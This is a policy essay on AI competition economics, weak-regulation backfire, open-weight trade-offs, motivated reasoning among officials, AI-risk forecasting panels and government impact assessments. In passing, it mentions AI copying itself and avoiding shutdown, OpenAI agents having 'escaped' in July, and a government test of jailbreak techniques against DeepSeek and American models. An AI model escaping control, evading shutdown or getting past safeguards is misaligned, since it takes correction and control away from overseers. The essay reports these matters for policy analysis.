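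The result about the number of companies depends partly on the assumption that they divide a fixed pool of resources. A new company may bring its own money and chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives each lab its own computing power. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 53% for two labs and 81% for four. A rule on research spending that applied to all the labs would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

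These figures are sensitive to several choices:

- **Danger per lab.** Gan's main version assumes that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each lab adds a fixed danger of its own, labs may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.
- **Strength of the contest.** Gan sets the reward for arriving early at the level that makes three labs race at the assumed speed. Removing that reward closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If labs already count all the danger their own research creates, removing it closes only 39%.
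- **Whether time buys safety.** Safety knowledge accumulates during a delay. If it didn't, slowing down would only lengthen exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

The last assumption matters most for the pacing dispute, because the case for a slower frontier fails without it.

Both models have companies fix their strategy at the start. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can instead stop at any time and watch whether the other does. If each learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. If they learn too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. Both also keep racing if each thinks its rival is too likely never to stop. Placing outside evaluators inside each lab, as Amodei proposes, could speed up detection. But Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, somewhat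 faster detection can make things worse, because each company then prefers to wait until the other has stopped.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it, for instance into an application that writes clinical notes, an example Benjamin Laufer gives in Fast Company Middle East. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a paper since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The basic version has five steps:

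1. The regulator announces the minimum levels.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The general developer brings the product to safety level g, at a cost of g².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level s, at a cost of (s − g)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to s, because buyers pay more for a safer product.

If the two companies split the revenue equally, the general developer earns s/2 − g² and the specialist earns s/2 − (s − g)². Without a rule, each adds 0.25 to safety, because beyond that, more safety would cost a company more than it brings in. The table shows the effects of two rules.

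| | General developer's safety | Specialist adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the product would reach a safety level of 0.50. A legal minimum of 0.49 makes it less safe, because the general developer knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.49 without its help, and so spends nothing on safety. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit.

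Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the basic version, there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that has this effect, unless one company takes all the revenue. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A minimum at or above 0.5 never does.

Strong rules on both companies double the product's safety and leave both better off. They could not have reached this result through an informal promise. If the general developer voluntarily went to 0.5, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, and the general developer would earn 0.125, less than with no promise. The law makes each company's promise credible. But if the final minimum is above 2, costs exceed revenue and nobody makes the product.

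This result counts against regulating only the uses of AI, a popular alternative to the EU, California and New York laws. It doesn't count against those laws, because their main duties fall on developers of general models. The basic version of the economic model also has only one company of each kind, so an assessor who relied on it would find no harm to competition even if a rule would drive small rivals out of business.

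### When rivalry or openness improves safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable view of competition by studying everyday failures. For example, several travel agencies might buy a chatbot from the same provider. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals. Each agency ignores its rivals' losses when deciding how much to invest in safety, so competing agencies invest more than they would to maximise the industry's joint profit.

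In Tsoy's equations, the difference between the amount of safety data competition produces and the amount joint profit would justify depends on how similar the companies' products are. With three companies, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, competition produces about 29% more. This supports competition over a cartel, but not unlimited entry, because more rivals also mean lower profits, which reduce what each company invests. The provider may invest more when it has more customers, but it may still invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit.

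Tsoy also finds that minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, and attributes the opposite result in Laufer and colleagues' work to their simple cost function and their treatment of competition and bargaining. Very strict standards can still drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy and Bueno de Mesquita's group could both be right, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency bears much of the harm from its chatbot's mistakes through damage to its reputation, whereas an AI lab that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm. Competition may therefore improve safety where customers notice a failure and punish the company responsible, but worsen it where the harm falls on everyone.

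Competition can also make companies release models later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses two companies that each choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. A large advantage from being first tempts both to release too early. But if their models are likely to share the same flaws and private testing is unreliable, each may wait to learn from the other's release. The companies then release less, or later, than would maximise their joint profit. This could benefit the public if the potential harm is large. The paper assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, so its analysis does not apply to open-weight models.

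Gan's model gives the most favourable result for openness. If every lab published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added to the shared frontier. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. Gan also considers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, which leaves out attackers who use a published AI model to make a weapon.

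A more practical argument for open weights is that they allow outside scrutiny, which Jensen Huang also stressed in his letter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that open weights expose models to more varied conditions than one company could arrange. It also argues that people have bypassed the safeguards on closed models so easily that closing the weights offers little protection against deliberate misuse.

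The point about scrutiny is strong, but the one about safeguards is too sweeping. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation that tested models with common techniques for bypassing safeguards. The most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Safeguards can evidently stop many simple attacks, though anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them.

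### Building capacity before imposing rules

Two proposals try to reduce the conflict. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) rejects the idea that safer AI must mean slower progress. It recommends that governments avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well later by hiring experts, securing access to information and creating flexible legal powers. The argument assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that its military uses will eventually require some oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years.

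They reply to supporters of a free market that nobody wants one in nuclear weapons, and that an unprepared government may regulate harshly or badly when it finally acts. The June order on Anthropic's models, which was soon partly reversed, fits that warning. To those who want strict rules now, they reply that governments predict technology poorly and find old rules hard to remove. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

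The three open-weight policies show what better information could be worth. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.4%, a government that doesn't know which is correct does best with compulsory assessment, at an expected net loss of $1.4 billion a year. A government that knew would choose no limit at 0.2% and a ban at 1.4%, and its average loss would be $0.35 billion, so knowing the probability is worth about $1 billion a year.

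This is a reason to build capacity, but not necessarily to delay rules. Leaving open-weight models unrestricted in the meantime would cost $0.6 billion a year more than assessing them. A government can assess models while it hires experts, and the assessments would give it some of the information it needs. Winter and Bullock's best reply is that early rules tend to stay in place after they stop being useful, which the example leaves out.

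They go further and say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. Similar reasoning could justify severe restrictions on AI, which they oppose. They avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only downside that really matters. They also say their policies would place a negligible burden on companies, which an assessor could check by recording the staff time and delays that each request for information causes.

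### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving American labs legal protection for cooperating on security, as well as protection against distillation of their models. In return, the labs would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could run the models themselves or choose among competing hosts, which would push prices towards the cost of computing.

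Chinese open-weight models are already popular. By April 2026, Chinese labs' models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models. American releases would offer an alternative and restore some of the benefits of competition that an antitrust exemption might remove. They would do less for competition at the frontier, because the labs would keep their newest models closed. In Gan's model, labs also still have a reason to race when releases are late, because arriving first earns a reward.

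The models in the exchange must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but concedes the range is narrow. The best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind on hacking, so an American release would have to be no more than about that old to compete. A model that new may have the abilities that make publication dangerous.

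The proposal also has a problem when a model fails its evaluation. If labs kept their antitrust protection, the public would not get what it was promised in return. If labs lost the protection, an honest finding of danger would end their cooperation on safety, and evaluators would be under pressure to pass the model. A fair test of the proposal is whether independent evaluators, working without a release deadline, find models that meet all three conditions.

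### What an assessor could measure

The models disagree partly because they describe different harms and partly because they assume different facts. Some of those facts are open to measurement.

| Measurement | How it would help choose |
|---|---|
| Safety and speed budgets before and after a new lab enters | If the lab draws resources from its rivals and their safety share falls, this supports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If it brings its own resources, Gan's model fits better. |
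| Customers gained per month of lead | A large, lasting gain supports the racing models. Easy switching weakens them. |
| A general developer's safety spending after a rule on specialists alone | A fall supports Laufer and colleagues. No fall in total safety spending supports Tsoy. |
| Share of accident costs that companies pay | A high share makes Tsoy's account of competition more plausible. |
| Flaws that rival models share, and how many of them private tests catch | Shared flaws and poor tests make the waiting that Choi and colleagues describe more likely. |
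| Progress on safety problems during a delay | No progress would undermine the case for pacing in Gan's model. |

Company accounts can supply some of the figures. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. Dividing that share between safety and capability research is harder, because the same experiment can advance both and a company can choose the more flattering label. Outside evaluators would need to classify samples of the work, using definitions fixed before a new rule takes effect. Otherwise a lab could appear to respond to the rule by renaming research it was already doing.

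## Experiments on whether assessments change minds

Better measurements help settle a dispute only if the people on each side read them in roughly the same way. Psychologists have reason to doubt that they do because of motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to fit what they already believe or want. Most experiments on motivated reasoning have tested ordinary citizens, but two teams have tested the officials and politicians who write and read assessments.

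### Reading the same table under different labels

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,053 staff of the World Bank and 825 of the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. Each respondent chose which of two conclusions a table of four numbers supported. For about a fifth of them, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. The others saw the same numbers presented as counts of places where the poorest 40% had gained or lost income, with and without a rise in the minimum wage. Answering correctly requires comparing rates, and people who compare only two of the raw numbers usually get it wrong. The share who answered correctly was 65% for the skin cream but only 45% for the minimum wage, below the 50% expected from guessing.

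Ideology explains part of that gap. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, respondents who most wanted equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those with neutral views. When the data showed the opposite, those who most favoured inequality were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly. Views on inequality made no difference to answers about skin cream. But effects of 6 or 7 points can't easily account for a gap of 20, so the minimum-wage version was probably also harder to follow. Respondents with economics degrees did better on both versions, but the gap between versions was not significantly smaller for them.

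The wording of a choice affected decisions more than ideology did. Banuri and colleagues also asked participants to choose between a safe and a risky treatment for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. The risky treatment was chosen by 22% when the outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 65% when they were described as deaths.

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran similar tests on 954 Danish city councillors. In some tests, councillors compared two invented schools. One had 47 satisfied parents and 9 dissatisfied ones (84% satisfied), and the other had 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied (77%). In others, they compared two road contractors. When the options were labelled A and B, between 73% and 77% of councillors picked the better one. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84–98% of councillors whose ideology fitted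 the correct answer chose it, compared with 38–61% of those whose ideology clashed with it most.

The effect is more reliable on some topics than others. Among the councillors, it was not statistically significant when the public road contractor was the better one. Baekgaard and colleagues also gave the test to 1,006 ordinary Danes, who showed the bias on schools but not on roads, a less political subject.

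In another experiment, the councillors compared public and private providers of rehabilitation after injuries. Some saw a table with figures for one kind of injury and others for three or five, and every row in a table favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, more evidence increased the influence of ideology, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Their regression estimates imply that about 77% of the strongest supporters of private services chose correctly with one row and 92% with five, compared with about 50% and 42% of the strongest supporters of public services. Much of the increase in the gap therefore came from people getting better at finding an answer they liked. The extra rows had no significant effect of this kind when the public provider was better, or among ordinary Danes, so the experiment is weak evidence that longer assessments make politicians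 more stubborn.

Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they expect facts to affect political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence for years, but an online survey can't test this.

Discussion may help sooner. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered Banuri and colleagues' questions alone in the morning and then in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the minimum-wage table rose by 12%, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of counting deaths instead of lives saved. Banuri and colleagues suggest this is because the table has a right answer, which a colleague can point out, whereas the choice of treatment depends on preferences. Comparing two models'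 hacking abilities is like reading the table, while deciding how much access to give up for a lower risk of attack is more like choosing a treatment.

Evidence may also work better when it answers a person's own reasons. In earlier experiments, a chatbot discussed a conspiracy theory with someone who believed it and offered facts tailored to that person's beliefs. Belief fell substantially and durably. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* reports that this also worked when participants thought the chatbot was a person. An ordinary impact assessment gives everyone the same document, so these results favour letting critics put their objections to the assessors and get answers.

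### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

An adversarial collaboration brings opponents together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes an eight-week collaboration in spring 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record, and the other two were specialists. Participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

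At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. A government that would restrict AI only if the risk exceeded 1% would have restricted it based on the worried group's median but not the sceptics', both at the start and at the end.

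Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed on a good deal. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). The worried group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity over the next thousand years, including through large falls in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

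The two groups disagreed mostly about how fast things would go wrong. They differed on when AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They disagreed because the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the reasoning that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

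These are disagreements about facts, but nobody can check most of them soon. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the groups' median members. The groups also mostly wanted answers to different questions. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so an assessor would need both kinds of evidence to persuade both groups.

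Adversarial collaboration has a somewhat better record among academics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said their projects had changed someone's beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave complicated answers. Some of the scholars quoted had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. They could run studies together to find out, which the AI group could not do for events in 2100.

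A larger, earlier project had much the same result as the one on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report on a 2022 tournament that rewarded specialists and superforecasters for sharing their best arguments over four months. Neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 169 participants' answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. It found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their track records have not shown which group to trust.

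### Whether views have converged since

Experts and superforecasters have moved somewhat closer on how important AI will be, which is a separate question from how dangerous it will be. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, 264 of the experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Visible progress in AI is a more likely cause than persuasion.

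The two groups are also close on moderately large harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They may still disagree about extinction, since the groups in 2023 also agreed more about broader harms than about extinction. The survey closed on 10 June, before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. That escape may be the kind of demonstration that sceptics had said would influence them.

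Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but it counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, while Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A minister who saw only the percentages might overestimate how much the two groups of experts disagreed.

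*Why They Disagree* looks for four sources of disagreement in arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast: definitions, facts, causes and morals. Sorting a dispute this way before commissioning research would show which parts the research could affect.

Assumptions about progress also complicate the forecasts. The institute's experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances rapidly. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, a 2025 critique, objects that the "slow" scenario already describes something close to artificial general intelligence. If so, the 2% estimate does not apply to a world where progress is slow in the ordinary sense.

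Outside these panels, the most prominent estimates remain far apart. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) said that forecasts still "vary wildly". It contrasted the 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 given by the institute's experts with a 25% chance of human extinction within decades, which it attributed to Dario Amodei. The percentages understate the difference because extinction is a narrower event than catastrophe.

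Agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts, so their agreement adds little evidence. Selection can produce misleading agreement among people too. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate beforehand was around 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The choice of panel members can therefore change a panel's estimate much more than eight weeks of argument changed any person's estimate.

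*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in October 2026, objects to using such figures at all. Its authors support forecasting in general, and one of them advises the institute's panel. They argue that estimates of extinction risk aren't based on a validated model, so a government can't properly justify to people why it restricted their freedom because of one. This is a serious problem for an assessment meant to make a decision acceptable to the losers. It is less serious when the assessment measures an ability, such as whether a model can break into a particular network, because opponents can repeat the test.

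### Procedures that keep values visible

In multi-criteria mapping, each participant chooses which options to compare and which criteria matter, scores every option on every criterion, and gives each criterion a weight. When unsure, participants give both a pessimistic and an optimistic score. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores. The researcher then compares the participants' rankings and looks for the causes of the differences, without asking participants to agree on a single estimate.

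Suppose an open-weight developer and a security official use the method on the three policies from the earlier example. They agree on the scores, which are again invented and run from 0 to 100. The developer puts 60% of the weight on access and 40% on safety, while the official puts 20% on access and 80% on safety.

| | Access score | Safety score | Developer's total | Official's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
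| A: no limit | 100 | 20–60 | 68–84 | 36–68 |
| B: assessment | 60–80 | 50–80 | 56–80 | 52–80 |
| C: ban | 10 | 80–90 | 38–42 | 66–74 |

The developer prefers A on both the pessimistic and the optimistic scores. The official prefers C on the pessimistic scores and B on the optimistic ones. Better evidence on how well compulsory assessment works could therefore settle the official's choice between B and C. It would be much less likely to change the choice of the developer, who disagrees with the official only about weights. Neither ranks B last on either set of scores, so it is an obvious place to start negotiating.

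Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, tried the method on a genetically modified crop. Participants could raise any issue and compare the crop with other ways of farming, neither of which ordinary risk assessment allowed. Stirling and Mayer found the European Union's procedure for such crops narrowly framed by comparison. They designed the exercise to map different views, not to bring opinions together or prescribe one solution. Mayer and Stirling (2004), in *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, argue that whoever chooses the questions determines the answers, so experts should not choose them alone.

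In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked the public to propose the options. They showed participants short stories about harms from AI in the news media, such as political manipulation and job losses. Participants suggested who should do what about each harm, and a second group rated the suggestions. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 228 proposals covering ten harms. Experts still shaped the result. The researchers dropped proposals that could not become policy, and one researcher replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed easier to address through regulation.

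Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, then combined such ratings with other evidence. They scored each set of policies as

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the expected reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support, and α, β and γ are the weights on each. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. For M, a language model rewrote each story as if the policies were in force, and a model matched to the public's earlier ratings judged how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. For political manipulation there were 31 proposals and so 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible combinations, too many to check one by one. A search program kept and recombined the better ones.

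The weights changed the recommendations substantially. Equal weights led to only a few cheap and popular policies being recommended, while a high weight on reducing harm led to many more. Users can see how the weights affect the recommendations, which is an advantage over a cost-benefit total with one set of values built in. But M measures how much harm people would think a policy prevents, which may differ from how much it would actually prevent.

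These two projects widened the options and recorded public priorities, but neither brought its respondents together to discuss them. In a citizens' panel, a varied group of people would question witnesses and deliberate before making a recommendation. They might well respond to expert estimates without adopting expert preferences. In the institute's surveys, the public put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at only 35%, about half the superforecasters' figure. Yet only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Learning the experts' risk estimates could make the public even more cautious.

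A panel's effect on its own members is also weak evidence of whether anyone else would accept its advice. Researchers could test this by describing the same decision to people who lose from it and telling only a randomly chosen half that a citizens' panel had recommended it.

### What changes when money is at stake

Nobody in the World Bank or Danish experiments gained or lost money from the conclusion they picked. A company's lobbyist may interpret a table correctly and still argue for the opposite conclusion. Experiments on motivated reasoning measure what people believe, but a company can keep its position after its staff have changed their minds. It can also accept a compromise without anyone changing their mind, for instance because a court case would cost more.

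Expert panels deliberately remove much of this pressure. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously, and the forecasting tournament rewarded good arguments. Neither arrangement resembles a negotiation in which one side owns the test data, pays some of the experts or can threaten to withdraw a product. Banuri and colleagues note that even officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and hiding contestable assumptions in footnotes. Their experiments don't measure how often this happens or how much it affects decisions.

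Financial stakes could also make assessments more accurate. Nvidia has a reason to look for errors in an Anthropic study that favours restrictions on open-weight models, and Anthropic has a reason to look for errors in Nvidia's reply. Small open-weight developers and ordinary users may have just as much reason to object but lack the staff to do it. Researchers could study some effects of stakes and unequal resources by paying opposing teams according to which policy a neutral judge chooses and giving one team a larger budget for analysis. But a prize of a few hundred dollars would be a poor substitute for the billions a company could lose because of a rule.

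## Studies of government impact assessments

Governments have written thousands of impact assessments for decisions involving substantial sums of money. Researchers have scored the contents of these documents, compared the scores with later court outcomes, and interviewed the officials who wrote them. Scoring covers the most cases but provides the weakest evidence of whether an assessment changed a decision.

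### What the documents contain

In a scorecard study, trained readers check assessments against a list of items that a good one should contain, such as an estimate of total costs or a comparison with other options. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reviews scorecard studies from the United States and Europe, along with other evidence. In one study, 69% of 74 American analyses of environmental rules gave no quantitative information about net benefits. Analyses written up to 1990 contained an average of 30.0 of the 76 items on the list and later ones contained 30.5, so they had barely improved with practice. The European Commission's early assessments were weaker still, with only 19% of the first 70 giving a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65% of the American analyses.

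The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, graded US agencies' impact analyses on whether they covered each subject and how well. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) reports the grades for 130 major rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Two readers gave each analysis up to five points each for its treatment of the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. The average total was 10.7 out of 20, and the best was 18. Agencies did worst on the problem, often giving little evidence that it existed or of what caused it. Only 31% of the analyses gave a reasonably thorough account of who would bear the costs, and only 21% gave one of who would receive the benefits. The analyses therefore usually contained little evidence on whether a rule favoured large firms.

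*Comparing the Content of Regulatory Impact Assessments in the UK and the EU* (Fritsch, Radaelli and Schrefler, 2013), a later European study, is more encouraging. It coded 477 British assessments and 296 from the European Commission, all from 2005 to 2010. Unlike earlier scorecards, it gave credit for an item if the assessment explained why that item didn't apply. The table shows the percentage of assessments that contained each item.

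| | UK 2005 | UK 2010 | Commission 2005 | Commission 2006 | Commission 2007 | Commission 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs in numbers | 67 | 80 | 46 | 54 | 82 | 80 |
| Benefits in numbers | 45 | 57 | 24 | 37 | 67 | 42 |
| Net benefits or cost-effectiveness | 4 | 51 | 10 | 14 | 27 | 16 |
| Environmental effects | 24 | 32 | 39 | 43 | 61 | 64 |

The Commission's figures rose sharply in 2007, when a new internal board began to review its drafts. Fritsch and colleagues think the board may have caused this, though they can't separate its effect from that of growing experience. Some of the gain was later lost, and they suggest that officials rushed some assessments because of the financial crisis and the approaching change of Commission.

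Britain's largest improvement came after new guidelines in 2007 added two summary pages on objectives, costs and benefits. The share of British assessments with a figure for net benefits or cost-effectiveness rose from 16% in 2007 to 54% in 2008. Officials may have been thinking harder about net benefits, or they may only have been completing the new summary pages.

A scorecard can't show which of these explanations is right, because it records what a document contains, not whether the contents are true or whether anyone used them. Ellig gives the example of a US rule on inspecting catfish processing plants. The agency's risk assessment had found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. Its impact analysis nevertheless predicted that the rule would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because the analysts had assumed that catfish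 carry salmonella as often as chickens do. A simple checklist would still give the agency credit for quantifying the benefits.

Scorecards can also underrate a useful assessment. When the Commission assessed a proposal on postal services, it had a study with figures that some people doubted. Officials decided not to rely on the figures, to keep the discussion on the substance of the proposal. Researchers who interviewed those involved judged that this had helped officials learn, but the assessment would lose points on a scorecard for its missing numbers.

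### Whether better analysis leads to different rules

Hahn and Tetlock found "little compelling evidence" that economic analysis had a large overall effect on American regulation, although they could not rule one out. In a study of 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991, the rules that the government rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the ones it adopted. If officials had followed the analysis closely, the rejected rules should have cost much more per life saved. Final rules were also no better value than the proposals they came from. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005, 14 had higher costs than benefits on the government's own figures, yet agencies adopted them.

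The economists who work on these rules are more positive. When a researcher asked economists at the Environmental Protection Agency about 12 rules, they said that analysis had reduced costs in all 12 and increased benefits in five. They were judging their own work, but they also admitted that analysis had seldom led the agency to consider a different kind of solution, although it had helped to settle details such as how strict a limit should be.

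Hahn and Tetlock still want governments to do more analysis of proposed rules. They argue that officials may drop bad ideas early because they know they will have to publish an analysis, and that studies of published rules miss this effect. Analysis is also cheap. At about $720,000 for each major rule, analysing and reviewing 100 rules a year would cost $72 million. A modest improvement to one large rule could repay that. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is evidence that analysis improves regulation.

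Court rulings offer a more direct test, since American judges can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) checked whether courts had later overturned any part of the regulations changed by 126 of the rules that Mercatus had graded. Courts had done so for 23 of the 126 rules (18%).

Better analysis was associated with a lower risk of defeat only when the agency explained how the analysis affected its decision. For those rules, each extra point of quality on the 20-point scale lowered the probability of defeat by 3.7 percentage points. An improvement of one standard deviation, about 2.8 points, lowered it by 10.5 percentage points, a large drop given the average risk of 18%. When the agency didn't explain its use of the analysis, quality made no detectable difference. Explaining how a very poor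 analysis (a score of 5 or less) affected the decision increased the risk.

The estimates are imprecise because there were only 23 defeats and the model adjusts for about 20 other features of the rules and agencies. A few different verdicts could change the results noticeably. Agencies that take more care over their analysis may also take more care over their legal arguments. But the pattern fits earlier interviews reported by Carrigan and colleagues, in which federal officials thought that good analysis helps in court, especially when the agency has relied on it.

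The prospect of judicial review may help explain why agencies often don't say how they used their analyses. For 59% of the 130 rules, Ellig found no explanation of how the analysis had affected any decision. The agencies may have ignored their own work, but some may have used it without saying so, because relying openly on an analysis invites a judge to examine it. The courts therefore encourage good analysis mainly among agencies willing to risk that scrutiny.

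Judicial review doesn't seem to favour opponents of regulation. Carrigan and colleagues summarise an earlier study of major cases about economic analysis, in which courts rejected 57% of the challenges. When courts ruled against the agency, they suggested that it had regulated too much in 44% of the decisions and too little in 56%.

### What officials did with 32 assessments

Interviews can reveal uses of impact assessments that agencies don't write down. *What's an Impact Assessment to Do?* (Dunlop, Radaelli and Russel, 2010) brought together 32 case studies of British and EU assessments, nearly all from 2003 to 2006, which other researchers had written from interviews and documents. It scored each case on 42 variables and sorted the assessments by use. Some assessments had more than one use, so the counts add up to more than 32.

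| Use | UK | EU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: justifying a decision already taken or satisfying a formality | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Political: helping politicians or departments control or win an argument | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Learning: improving officials' understanding of the policy | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Dialogue: answering the concerns of those affected | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The total for learning leaves out one EU case with weak effects. It also depends on how much learning a case must show to be counted, since 19 cases in the same paper have some features of learning.

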